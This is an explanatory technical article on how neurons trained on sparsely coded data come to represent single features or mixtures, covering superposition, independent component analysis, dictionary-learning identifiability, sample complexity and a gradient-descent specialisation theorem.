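# Feature learning under sparse coding: when a neuron learns one feature and when it learns a mixture

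## What is sparse coding, and what does it mean for a neuron to learn one feature?

Sparse coding describes each input in a dataset as a combination of a few elements from a large stock. A photograph, for example, combines some dozens of edges and patches out of the many thousands that photographs can contain, and a sentence mentions only a few of the things it could mention. Researchers use sparse coding to model images, text and speech, and theorists use it to study what neural networks learn. Training sets the weights of a network's hidden units, or neurons. If the data really do have underlying elements, theorists can ask precisely whether each neuron ends up responding to one of them or to a mixture, and for some networks they can prove the answer.

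The elements go by the name of features. A feature is one hidden cause in the data, and the model represents it as a direction M_j in the space of inputs. Feature j enters an input with some strength z_j, which is zero when the feature is absent. With D features in all, the input is

x = z_1 M_1 + z_2 M_2 + … + z_D M_D + noise,

or x = Mz + noise for short. The matrix M, whose columns are the feature directions, is the dictionary. The word "sparse" refers to z: in any one input only k of its D entries differ from zero, and k is much smaller than D.

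For example, let the input have d = 5 dimensions, and let there be D = 5 features, of which k = 2 are active at a time. The feature directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. If an input contains feature 2 at strength 1 and feature 4 at strength 0.5, then z = (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0), and x is M_2 + 0.5 M_4 plus noise. An observer sees only the five numbers in x. All five may well be non-zero, because M_2 and M_4 need not line up with the data's axes (pixels, say), so the sparsity of z may not be visible in x. Someone who knew the dictionary could recover z by taking the dot product of x with each feature direction. Apart from the noise, M_2·x equals 1, M_4·x equals 0.5, and the other three dot products are zero.

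A neuron can do the same job. It computes w·x, where w is its vector of learned weights, subtracts a threshold b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This non-linear function is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A neuron with w = M_2 and b = 0.3 outputs 0.7 on the input above and, ignoring noise, outputs zero whenever feature 2 is absent. Five such neurons, one for each column of M, would read off every entry of z that exceeds the threshold. The number of neurons, m, need not equal D, and much depends on which is larger.

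Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved theorems about small networks trained on data of this kind. Their main setting is a larger version of the five-dimensional example, with as many features as dimensions, all at right angles, and k at most slightly below √d. An active feature has a strength of at least 1/√k, positive or negative. The noise can be larger overall than the signal, but it spreads over all d directions while the signal sits in a few, so a threshold near 1/(2√k) still separates present features from absent ones. The network has to predict the sign of a weighted sum of all the strengths, and one good solution gives each feature its own neuron (with a mirror-image partner for negative strengths). The features are deliberately at right angles, so if trained neurons still contain mixtures, overlap between the features cannot be the reason.

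### Edges in photographs

The model comes from the study of vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges, each in a small patch of the visual field, at one orientation and one scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether coding natural scenes sparsely would produce the same properties. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and fitted 192 basic patterns from which an algorithm could rebuild the patches. The algorithm minimised the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty on each coefficient a, such as log(1 + a²), which adds up to less for one large coefficient than for several moderate ones.

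The patterns started out random, but after about 400,000 presentations of patches, the vast majority had become small oriented edges at various scales. Their bandwidth, the range of spatial frequencies each one covers, averaged 1.1 octaves, close to the roughly 1.5 octaves of simple cells. Principal components analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, produces patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them resemble no known cell. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied the case D > d, in which the dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions.

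The procedure's objective explicitly rewarded sparsity, though it did not specify edges. Ordinary network training has no sparsity term. It adjusts weights to reduce the error on some task, and what the neurons come to represent is a by-product. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that algorithms with guarantees for finding a dictionary already exist, but that these do not explain how a network trains. A proof that the features can be found does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds them.

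### What "one neuron, one feature" can mean

When people say that a neuron represents a feature, they may be referring to the direction of its weights, the inputs that make it fire, or the effects of its firing.

Alignment is the cosine between a neuron's weights w and a feature direction M_j. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A neuron is specialised if its weights align strongly with one feature and only weakly with all the others. Most of the theorems are about alignment because one can follow it through training step by step and compute it from w and M without running any inputs.

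Selectivity describes which inputs make a neuron fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict version for language models, in which the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. A neuron can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other.

A neuron affects the output through its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, which later layers receive. One can ask whether this always pushes the network's behaviour in the same way. Huang and colleagues test this by taking a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replacing the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt with a different year. They then check whether the answer changes to match the new year, as it should if the neuron represents the concept of the year.

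A neuron can align strongly with one feature without responding selectively to it, as the five-dimensional example shows. Suppose a neuron has weights w = 0.9 M_1 + 0.22 (M_2 + M_3 + M_4 + M_5). Its alignment is about 0.9 with feature 1 and about 0.22 with each of the others, so most people would call it specialised. Suppose also that two features are active at a time, with strengths between 0.3 and 1. If features 2 and 3 are active at full strength, w·x is 0.44. If features 1 and 2 are active at 0.3 each, w·x is only about 0.34. Any threshold low enough for the neuron to fire in the second case also makes it fire in the first, where feature 1 is absent. Raising the threshold to 0.45 prevents the neuron from firing without feature 1, but it also stops the neuron from firing when features 1 and 2 are both faint. If three features can be active, the neuron can fire without feature 1 even at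 this threshold, because three other features at full strength give w·x = 0.66. Selectivity therefore depends on the weights, the threshold and the data together. The part of a neuron's input that comes from active features other than its own is called interference.

If features overlap, a neuron perfectly aligned with one feature can still receive input from another. Suppose M_1 and M_2 have a cosine of 0.5 and the neuron's weights equal M_1. Feature 2 on its own, at full strength, then produces an input of 0.5. The definition of a specialised neuron therefore also requires weak alignment with all other features.

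Conversely, a neuron can fire only when one particular feature is present even though its weights mix two. For example, a neuron with weights w = (M_1 + M_2)/√2 gives equal weight to features 1 and 2. If feature 2 never exceeds a strength of 0.4 in the data, it can contribute at most about 0.28. With a threshold of 0.3 and no noise, the neuron then fires only when feature 1 is present.

Olshausen and Field had already found a mild version of the gap. They plotted the learned patterns and also mapped each unit's response to single spots of light. The responses were very similar to the patterns but somewhat more selective, because overlapping units in their scheme compete to represent the same part of the image.

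A neuron's selectivity and its effect on the model's output can be completely mismatched. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama-family language model that fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated things but has one effect, which is to promote the word "John". A unit can also respond very selectively to one thing and have little effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten name-detecting units of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many) and found a correlation of −0.56 between how selective a unit was and how much removing it changed the model's output. Ten units are too few to establish that selective units matter less,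 but the result is a reason not to assume that they matter more.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Both words describe what an investigator observes, usually by looking at the inputs that excite the neuron most, which can mislead. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often quite different. Whether concepts are unrelated is also a human judgement. A comment under the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and labels a unit that tracks entropy as polysemantic, because its activation rises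 both when things get warmer and when two gases mix.

Superposition describes how a network stores features, and investigators cannot see it by looking at one neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word for a representation of more features than there are dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature stored in it has to overlap with at least one of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add the condition that a single decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even a useless one.

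If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two neurons. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees makes one neuron compute (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and the other (z_1 − z_2)/√2. Each neuron then responds to both features because of the choice of axes, even though there are still only two features and they are still perpendicular. Adding or subtracting the two values, before any threshold cuts them off, recovers z_1 and z_2 up to a scale factor.

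A ReLU can discourage such rotations because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues explain this by comparison with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If the embeddings are rotated and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the model behaves exactly as before, so no axis of the embedding is special. A ReLU breaks this symmetry and makes the neuron axes what they call a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with the neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and sometimes the task calls for mixing. For example, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network that must multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximates each square by straight pieces, with neurons that respond to x + y or to x − y. Each of these neurons responds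 to both numbers, even though there are only two features and two dimensions are enough to represent them separately.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. The same essay acknowledges that it does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and says superposition probably explains a substantial share of cases. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, those in the image classifier InceptionV1, and blames architectural flaws and weak tools. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

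### Whether real data have such features

The sparse coding model assumes that the dictionary M exists in the data before any network is trained on them, a stronger assumption than most work on trained networks makes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers typically count as a feature any meaningful information they can extract from the activations, whether or not it corresponds to a factor that generated the data. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity is more serious when the question is whether neurons learn single features, because the definition guarantees that they do in sufficiently large networks.

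Real data may not always fit the sparse coding model. Some properties, such as the overall brightness of an image, are present in nearly every input and so are not sparse. Others cannot be captured by a single direction with a strength attached. For example, Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, though researchers disagree about whether the circle is one feature or several correlated ones.

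Evidence from images and text also supports the model. Allen-Zhu and Li could reconstruct images from the first-layer weights of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on deliberately perturbed images, using on average no more than about 4 per cent of the weight vectors. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) introduces a measure that correctly estimates the number of active features in artificial sparse data, up to about 20 features. By this measure, the word representations inside several small language models are much sparser than random Gaussian data. This supports describing the representations as sparse sums of directions, but it does not show that the fitted directions are the true causes, because the measure estimates how many features are active, not which ones.

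We can only settle whether a neuron has learned a true feature by using data we constructed ourselves. Elhage and colleagues say they used synthetic inputs because no ground truth for features exists, and the theorems on alignment also concern data constructed to follow the model. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on both artificial images and photographs. They built the artificial images from known parts (single pixels, gratings, and overlapping edge-like patches), and the algorithm recovered the parts in every case, even when they overlapped. The photographs had no list of true parts to check against, so they compared the result with the visual cortex instead.

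## Why would the data favour the true features over mixtures of them?

A network receives only the inputs x, not the strengths z or the dictionary M. Its neurons can align with the true features only if the inputs contain information about the directions of those features. For some distributions of z, the inputs contain no such information, no matter how many there are.

### The rotation problem

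Take two features at right angles whose strengths z_1 and z_2 are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1. A scatter plot of the two strengths is a round cloud. Now define two mixtures, a = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and b = (z_1 − z_2)/√2. Each is again Gaussian with variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z_1 and z_2, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So a and b have every statistical property that z_1 and z_2 had. The input x = z_1 M_1 + z_2 M_2 also equals

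x = a (M_1 + M_2)/√2 + b (M_1 − M_2)/√2,

which is a sparse-coding formula with a different dictionary, one made entirely of mixtures. The two dictionaries produce exactly the same inputs with exactly the same probabilities.

The same holds for any angle and any number of features. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the general form. If Q is a rotation, Qz has the same distribution as z, so nobody can tell M from MQᵀ by looking at x. A larger network or a better training method would not help, because the information is missing from the data.

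The equal variances matter because if z_1 varied more than z_2, the cloud would be an ellipse with its long axis along feature 1. *σ-PCA* (2023) states that when the feature directions are perpendicular and the variances all differ, looking for the directions of greatest variance finds the features even if they are Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) identifies Gaussian features by making assumptions about which features affect which observed variables. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) lists two more sources of information, statistics that change over time and correlation between successive inputs. Without any of these, the features have to be non-Gaussian for the data to identify them.

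### How sparsity breaks the tie

Suppose the two strengths are sparse instead. Most inputs then contain neither feature, most of the rest contain exactly one, and only a few contain both. The scatter plot is a cross with its arms along the true features, so rotating it by 45 degrees visibly changes it. But its variance is still the same in every direction, so a method that uses only variances and pairwise correlations still can't distinguish the true features from mixtures of them. The difference first appears in the fourth moment, the average of a quantity's fourth power.

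Let each of D independent features be absent with probability 1 − p, and let its strength be +1/√p or −1/√p, equally often, when it is present. The variance is p · (1/p) = 1 and the fourth moment is p · (1/p²) = 1/p. Now project the input onto a direction of length one, as a neuron does before it applies its threshold. With perpendicular features the projection is s = u_1 z_1 + … + u_D z_D, where u_i is the direction's alignment with feature i and the squares of the u_i add up to 1. Expanding s⁴ and averaging removes every term that contains an odd power of some z_i, because positive and negative strengths cancel. Two kinds of term survive. The fourth powers contribute (1/p)Σu_i⁴. The products of two squares contribute 3 times the sum of u_i²u_j² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j, and that sum equals 1 − Σu_i⁴. Together,

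E[s⁴] = 3 + (1/p − 3) Σu_i⁴.

The sum Σu_i⁴ equals 1 when the direction is a single feature and 1/n when it is an equal mix of n features. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 3, and mixtures of many features approach that value.

| Chance p that a feature is active | One feature | Equal mix of 2 | Equal mix of 10 | Equal mix of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51.5 | 12.7 | 3.97 |
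| 0.1 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 3.07 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.99 |

The value 51.5 comes from two kinds of input. At p = 0.01 an active feature has strength ±10. Exactly one of the two features is active in 1.98 per cent of inputs, where s = ±7.07 and s⁴ = 2,500, which contributes 49.5 to the average. Both are active in 0.01 per cent of inputs. They cancel in half of these, and in the other half s⁴ = 40,000, which contributes the remaining 2. The mixture responds about twice as often as a single feature does, but less strongly, and the fourth power gives more weight to rare strong responses. A neuron with an alignment of 0.9 to one feature and about 0.22 to each of four others, like the one in the earlier example, scores about 67.

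At p = 1/3, every direction has a fourth moment of 3, so the fourth moment cannot distinguish single features from mixtures. The data are still not Gaussian, since each strength takes only three values, and the sixth moment would differ between a single feature (9) and a Gaussian variable (15). Above 1/3, single features have the lowest fourth moment, so a learner that maximised the fourth moment would move towards mixtures. Features that are active a third of the time are far from sparse, and the exact crossing point depends on the assumption that active strengths always have the same magnitude. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that active strengths follow a Gaussian distribution. A single feature's fourth moment, after scaling to variance 1, is then 3/p, which exceeds 3 for every p below 1.

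### Independent component analysis

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone raised it for neurons. Independent component analysis (ICA) takes linear mixtures of independent sources, such as several voices recorded by several microphones, and recovers the sources by searching for the least Gaussian projections of the data. It usually starts by whitening the data, which means rescaling them until the variance is the same in every direction. If there are as many features as dimensions and none is redundant, whitening also makes the feature directions perpendicular, so the calculation above applies even to dictionaries whose features were not perpendicular originally.

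Forré proves the general version of the table. Among all directions of length one, those whose fourth moment is furthest from 3 are exactly the single features with the most extreme fourth moment. If some features are rarer than others, only the rarest are furthest from 3, but when the features are sparse, each of the others is still a local peak, with a higher fourth moment than any nearby direction. This criterion alone would allow every neuron to learn the same feature. Zhai and colleagues therefore optimise a set of perpendicular directions together, and prove that with enough samples the best set is very close to the true dictionary.

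*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) restates the central theorem, which Comon proved in 1994. When there are as many observed dimensions as sources and the mixing matrix is invertible, the distribution of x determines the matrix if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source is allowed because there is no second one to rotate it with. The theorem does not depend on fourth moments, so it covers the case p = 1/3, where the fourth moment fails.

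"Determines" here means "determines up to order and scale". Renumbering the features leaves the data unchanged, and so does doubling M_j while halving z_j. Neither ambiguity affects whether neurons specialise, because a neuron aligned with a feature stays aligned when the feature is renumbered or rescaled.

The theorem assumes that the sources are independent, but real features often are not. At the extreme, if two features always occur together in the same proportion, the data are identical to those from one feature in the direction of their sum, so a neuron that learned the sum would not be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the exact distribution of x is known, which would take unlimited data. Gaussian noise is less of a problem, because Forré proves that the directions of non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable when it is added.

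### How much data it takes

Learning the true feature from finite data is difficult because the data look almost perfectly Gaussian along a random starting direction. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) measures this difficulty on data that are Gaussian in every direction but one. Along that hidden direction, the data are ±1 plus noise, and whitening equalises the variance in all directions so that variance can't reveal the hidden one. A random direction in d dimensions has an alignment of about 1/√d with the hidden direction. The loss depends on the fourth power of that alignment at lowest order, so the initial signal is of order 1/d², and the learner has to detect it above the sampling noise.

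FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, needs about d⁴ samples to find the direction in its first step. With d² samples, its alignment stayed at the level of a random guess. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the sample-by-sample method that trains neural networks, needs about d³. Ricci and colleagues reduced this to about d² by smoothing the loss, averaging it over directions far from the current one so that the flat region around the start has a slope. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, FastICA needs 100 million samples, SGD needs one million, and SGD with the smoothed loss needs 10,000. About d samples contain enough information in principle, but the known methods that use so few are essentially exhaustive searches, and d² is the established benchmark for algorithms that run in reasonable time.

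The d² result requires a loss matched to the data. The fourth moment works, but with the two measures of non-Gaussianity that ICA practitioners normally use, smoothed SGD stays at d³. The setting also differs from sparse coding because it has one hidden direction instead of D, and its ±1 signal is the opposite of sparse. Simulations of FastICA with a Laplace-distributed signal, which is usually small and occasionally large, gave similar results, so the lack of sparsity probably matters less than the single hidden direction.

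FastICA needed fewer samples on photographs than the theory predicts. On patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d². Ricci and colleagues suggest that natural images are non-Gaussian enough to make up for the algorithm's poor use of data. Projections onto the edge-like filters FastICA found had a fourth moment more than twice that of projections onto random directions.

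### Recovering a sparse dictionary

ICA uses sparsity only as one way of being non-Gaussian, whereas a second line of work uses the zeros directly. With p = 0.01, a list of feature j's strength in each of 10,000 samples has about 100 non-zero entries. The same list for a mixture of two features has about 199, because the two are rarely active in the same sample. The true features therefore give the sparsest lists obtainable by combining the observed coordinates.

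Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved this in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* for noiseless data with as many features as dimensions and randomly generated sparse strengths. With high probability, on the order of d log d samples are enough to rule out every other dictionary that explains the data at least as sparsely, again up to order and scale. When each input contains only a handful of features, far fewer samples would not be enough, because each feature has to appear at least once. An earlier argument required k + 1 samples for every possible combination of k active features. For 50 features with 5 active, that is about 13 million samples, while d log d is about 200 before constants.

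Minimising the number of non-zero entries is intractable, so Spielman and colleagues' algorithm minimises the sum of absolute values instead. It excludes the all-zero solution by requiring the solution to give the value 1 on one of the inputs, or on the sum of two. They proved that this recovers the whole dictionary when inputs contain up to about √d active features and there are at least about d² log² d samples. They also proved that the single-input version fails when the number of active features exceeds roughly √(d log d). A solution that combines all the features active in the chosen input can meet the requirement with a small weight on each, and once enough features are active, this mixture has a smaller sum of absolute values than any single feature. The data still determine the dictionary, but minimising the sum of absolute values no longer finds a feature. The √d limit is specific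 to this method, and later methods that Zhai and colleagues cite tolerate a constant fraction of features active at once.

### More features than dimensions

When the number of features D exceeds the dimension d, finding the features' directions and recovering their strengths become separate problems. Wang and Seigal note that if no feature is Gaussian, the distribution of x still determines the dictionary as long as no two features point along the same line. With one Gaussian feature, the same holds for almost every dictionary of up to d(d − 1)/2 features, or 45 features in ten dimensions. But x has only d entries, so no set of linear weights can recover all D strengths in z from it, even when M is known exactly.

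Sparsity can rule out alternatives to the true features. Consider three features in a plane, M_1 = (1, 0), M_2 = (0, 1) and M_3 = (1, 1)/√2, and the input (1, 1), which could be M_1 + M_2 or √2 M_3. If only one feature is ever active, the input must be √2 M_3. If two can be active, it is ambiguous. In general, the spark condition requires every set of 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, so that no two combinations of k features can produce the same input. This needs at least 2k dimensions. Under the same condition, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that enough sparse samples determine the dictionary and all the strengths, up to order and scale. Finding the strengths then requires a search for the sparsest combination of features that produces the input, which one neuron with one threshold cannot do.

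### What a task adds

All these results concern the data alone. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask what a network learns when it has to classify inputs. Their inputs can be any invertible, possibly non-linear, function of the hidden features, and the probability of each label depends on weighted sums of those features. If the network's last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are independent weighted sums, every best solution represents these sums linearly, but it may mix them in any way that the output weights can undo. The rotation problem therefore also arises in the loss, because the classification error is the same for every such mixture, however sparse and non-Gaussian the features are.

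Zhou and Klindt break the tie between true features and mixtures with further conditions. They assume non-negative features with exponentially distributed strengths, exactly as many neurons as features, non-negative activations with a fixed variance, and a preference for low energy, meaning a small average squared activation. The best solution then gives each neuron one feature. For example, suppose two features each have mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that carries one of them has an energy of 2, the variance plus the squared mean. A neuron that carries (z_1 + z_2)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its energy is 3. The difference (z_1 − z_2)/√2 would have an energy of only 1, but it takes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

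In simulations, networks with a ReLU and sparse non-negative features converged to one feature per neuron, though slowly. Networks without the ReLU recovered the features equally well as a group, but each neuron learned a mixture. Moderate departures from independence and from the exponential distribution had little effect on how well neurons aligned with individual features, but allowing negative feature strengths substantially worsened the alignment.

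If the layer has fewer neurons than there are independent weighted sums, the best solution is in general non-linear, and even the linear recovery fails. If the labels depend on fewer weighted sums than there are features, the layer can represent those sums linearly, but its neurons still represent mixtures of features. A sparse decoder can still recover every feature if the features are sparse and the sums satisfy the spark condition. Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders can work.

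### The best solution and the trained network

Zhou and Klindt assume that training reaches a global minimum of the loss, and the other guarantees have similar gaps. Zhai and colleagues prove that the best set of directions is the dictionary, but their proof that the algorithm finds it covers only starting points nearby. Spielman and colleagues have a complete guarantee, but for a series of linear programs that is unlike the training of any network. In their simulations, two standard dictionary-learning methods got stuck in wrong solutions even on fairly sparse problems, despite keeping the best of five random starts for each method.

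For a single direction and unlimited data, when p is below 1/3, every peak of Σu_i⁴, and so of the fourth moment, is a single feature, and some small change to any mixture increases both. The difficulty is in starting from a random direction, where the fourth moment is close to that of Gaussian noise. With 1,000 features and p = 0.01, it averages about 3.29, compared with 3 for pure Gaussian noise and 100 at a peak.

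A network trained on a task does not maximise the fourth moment either, so something else would have to move it towards the features. Ricci and colleagues found signs that image classifiers do move towards them. They tracked the first-layer filters of three convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) during training on ImageNet. The filters' projections were close to Gaussian at first, but their fourth moment rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, just as edge-like filters formed. The timing fits the idea that non-Gaussian structure guides the learning, but edge filters would raise the fourth moment whatever caused them to form.

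## How does gradient descent drive a neuron towards one feature?

Gradient descent reduces the training error in many small steps, without reference to features. But the better a neuron already aligns with a feature, the larger its steps along that feature can be, so a small initial lead for one feature can become very large.

### A race between features

A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Let a_j be a neuron's alignment with feature j, and suppose that each alignment grows at a rate equal to its own cube:

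da_j/dt = a_j³, so a_j(t) = a_j(0) / √(1 − 2a_j(0)²t).

Suppose the neuron's alignment with feature 1 starts at 1.05 and its alignment with feature 2 starts at 1, in arbitrary units, so feature 1 is 5 per cent ahead. The alignment with feature 1 becomes infinite at t = 0.454, when the alignment with feature 2 has only reached about 3.3. Most of the gap opens late, since at t = 0.4 the alignments are still 3.06 and 2.24. If each alignment grew in proportion to itself instead of its cube, both would increase by the same factor and the lead would stay at 5 per cent.

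An alignment cannot exceed 1. Holding the neuron's length fixed shrinks all its alignments by the same percentage at each moment, which does not change their ratios. The largest alignment then approaches 1 and the others fall towards zero.

Gradient ascent on the fourth moment would produce this cubic growth, because the fourth moment depends on the alignments through the sum of their fourth powers, and the slope of a fourth power is proportional to the cube. A training task can produce the same law. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, study Gaussian inputs, which contain no information about any special directions. To get each label, they apply one fixed function to the input's component along each of D hidden directions and add the results. The function's Hermite expansion splits it into parts of increasing degree. The part of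 degree q makes each alignment grow at a rate proportional to its (q − 1)th power, so the degree-four part gives the cube.

The degree-two part of the labels makes a neuron's alignment with each hidden direction grow in proportion to its current size, so the ratios between alignments stay the same. This can pull the neuron into the space that the hidden directions span, but not towards one of them in particular. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) analyses labels that have both a degree-two part and a higher-degree part. The degree-two part acts first, and the neuron then converges to the hidden direction it is most aligned with when the higher-degree part begins to dominate.

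Şimşek and colleagues prove that if the directions are perpendicular and the function has no parts of degree one or two, a neuron converges to the direction it starts nearest to. About D log D randomly initialised neurons are enough to find all D directions, or roughly 7,000 neurons for 1,000 directions. But if every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, and that amount exceeds a limit that falls roughly as 1/D, the average of all the directions becomes a minimum of the loss. In simulations with strongly overlapping directions, neurons got stuck at this average. The paper's training objective also rewards each neuron separately, so neurons don't affect one another as they do in ordinary training.

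### A theorem for sparse data

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a similar race occurs in a ReLU network trained on the sparse data described earlier, with d perpendicular features and k at most d^0.499. The feature strengths z_j are independent and symmetric around zero. Each z_j is ±1 in a fraction of inputs of order 1/d, and near ±1/√k in a fraction of order k/d. The label y is the sign of c_1z_1 + … + c_dz_d, with coefficients c_j of similar size.

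The network has m = d^(1+c₀) hidden units, with c₀ a small positive constant. Each unit computes

ReLU(w·x − b) − ReLU(−w·x − b),

so it is really a pair of mirror-image neurons, though it is simplest to call it one. The network adds up these outputs, and gradient descent adjusts the weights w to reduce the logistic loss, a standard measure of classification error. The starting weights are random Gaussian numbers with a very small standard deviation σ, so at first the network outputs almost nothing.

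The components of a neuron's weights along the features, w·M_1 to w·M_d, are then independent Gaussians. The largest is usually about σ√(2 log d) in size, but in a few neurons it is slightly larger. Allen-Zhu and Li single out neurons in which one squared component is at least 2.02σ² log d and no other exceeds 2.01σ² log d. The largest component can therefore be only about 0.25% larger in size than the next. It must also have the same sign as c_j. Otherwise, the neuron pushes the output in the wrong direction whenever the feature appears, and training shrinks the component.

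For example, with 1,000 features, 100,000 neurons and a cut-off of 4σ, about three neurons start above the cut-off with the right sign for any given feature. Each has only a 6 per cent chance of also exceeding 4σ, in either direction, on at least one of the other 999 features.

With high probability, every feature has at least one of these "lucky" neurons. Under the theorem, slightly more neurons than features, d^1.01, are enough for this, but only in the limit of very large d. Each feature needs a neuron that starts closer to it than to any other feature, and with random weights that takes about d log d neurons. d^1.01 exceeds d log d only when d is above about 10^281. At realistic sizes, the network needs several times as many neurons as features.

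### What the threshold does

For each input, the gradient moves a neuron's weights in the direction yx if the neuron fires and leaves them unchanged otherwise. While the network's output is close to zero, every input counts equally. Ignoring noise, the weights' component along M_j therefore grows in proportion to the average of y·z_j, counting only the inputs on which the neuron fires.

Without a threshold (b = 0), the two halves of the unit add up to exactly w·x, so the whole network is linear and the gradient is the same for every neuron. Every feature helps determine the label, so all the components grow at similar rates and every neuron moves towards the same mixture, c_1M_1 + … + c_dM_d.

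Allen-Zhu and Li start the threshold just below a lucky neuron's largest component and just above the others. Suppose, in units of σ, that the threshold is 4 and that the other active features add a roughly Gaussian amount, with standard deviation 1, to the neuron's input. When a feature appears at full strength, the neuron then fires 62 per cent of the time if the feature's component is 4.3, 16 per cent if it is 3, and 0.13 per cent if it is 1. As d grows, the gaps between the components and the threshold grow like √(log d) while the fluctuation stays the same size, so the first percentage moves towards 100 and the other two towards 0.

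The leading feature's component therefore grows at a rate of order 1/d. Any other feature barely affects whether the neuron fires, so it appears with positive and negative signs about equally often in the inputs that make the neuron fire, and its contributions nearly cancel. This difference in growth depends on the rare inputs in which a feature appears at full strength. At its weakest, even the leading feature adds only 4.3/√k to the neuron's input, which is less than the fluctuation once k exceeds about 18.

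After each step, Allen-Zhu and Li raise the threshold by a fixed amount, chosen so that the leading component grows at least 20 times as fast as the threshold. The other components grow more slowly than the threshold and fall further below it. Soon the neuron fires almost only when one of its few large features is present, which happens in a fraction of order k/d of the inputs. The growth of the other components slows by about the same factor. By the end of this phase, the threshold has risen by a factor of about d/k, ignoring logarithms, and the neuron's initial random components are negligible by comparison.

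The neurons select their features while the network still classifies at chance, with about 50 per cent accuracy.

In the next phase the loss falls, and inputs that the network already classifies confidently have less effect on the weight updates. The neuron's largest component stays the largest because it still determines when the neuron fires. Weight decay shrinks all of a neuron's components by the same percentage, so it doesn't change their order. The threshold stops rising at slightly below 1/√k, and the largest component continues to grow until it is at least 2√k times the threshold. Then even at its faintest strength of 1/√k, the neuron's feature gives it an input of at least twice the threshold, so the neuron fires whenever the feature is present, unless noise or interference is unusually large.

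### What the theorem guarantees

After enough training, the weights of every neuron i have the form

w_i = Σ_{j in N_i} α_ij c_j M_j + Σ_{j not in N_i} β_ij c_j M_j.

The set N_i contains the neuron's large components. Its size is bounded by a constant independent of d, and the starting weights alone determine which features belong to it. For order d of the neurons, N_i has exactly one member. Every β_ij is smaller than k/d^(1−c), where c is at most 0.001, while the single large coefficient α_ij in the specialised neurons is above d^(−c). Allen-Zhu and Li state this version for k = d^0.36. It holds from about d^1.01/η steps, where η is the step size, until d^(log d)/η steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in d.

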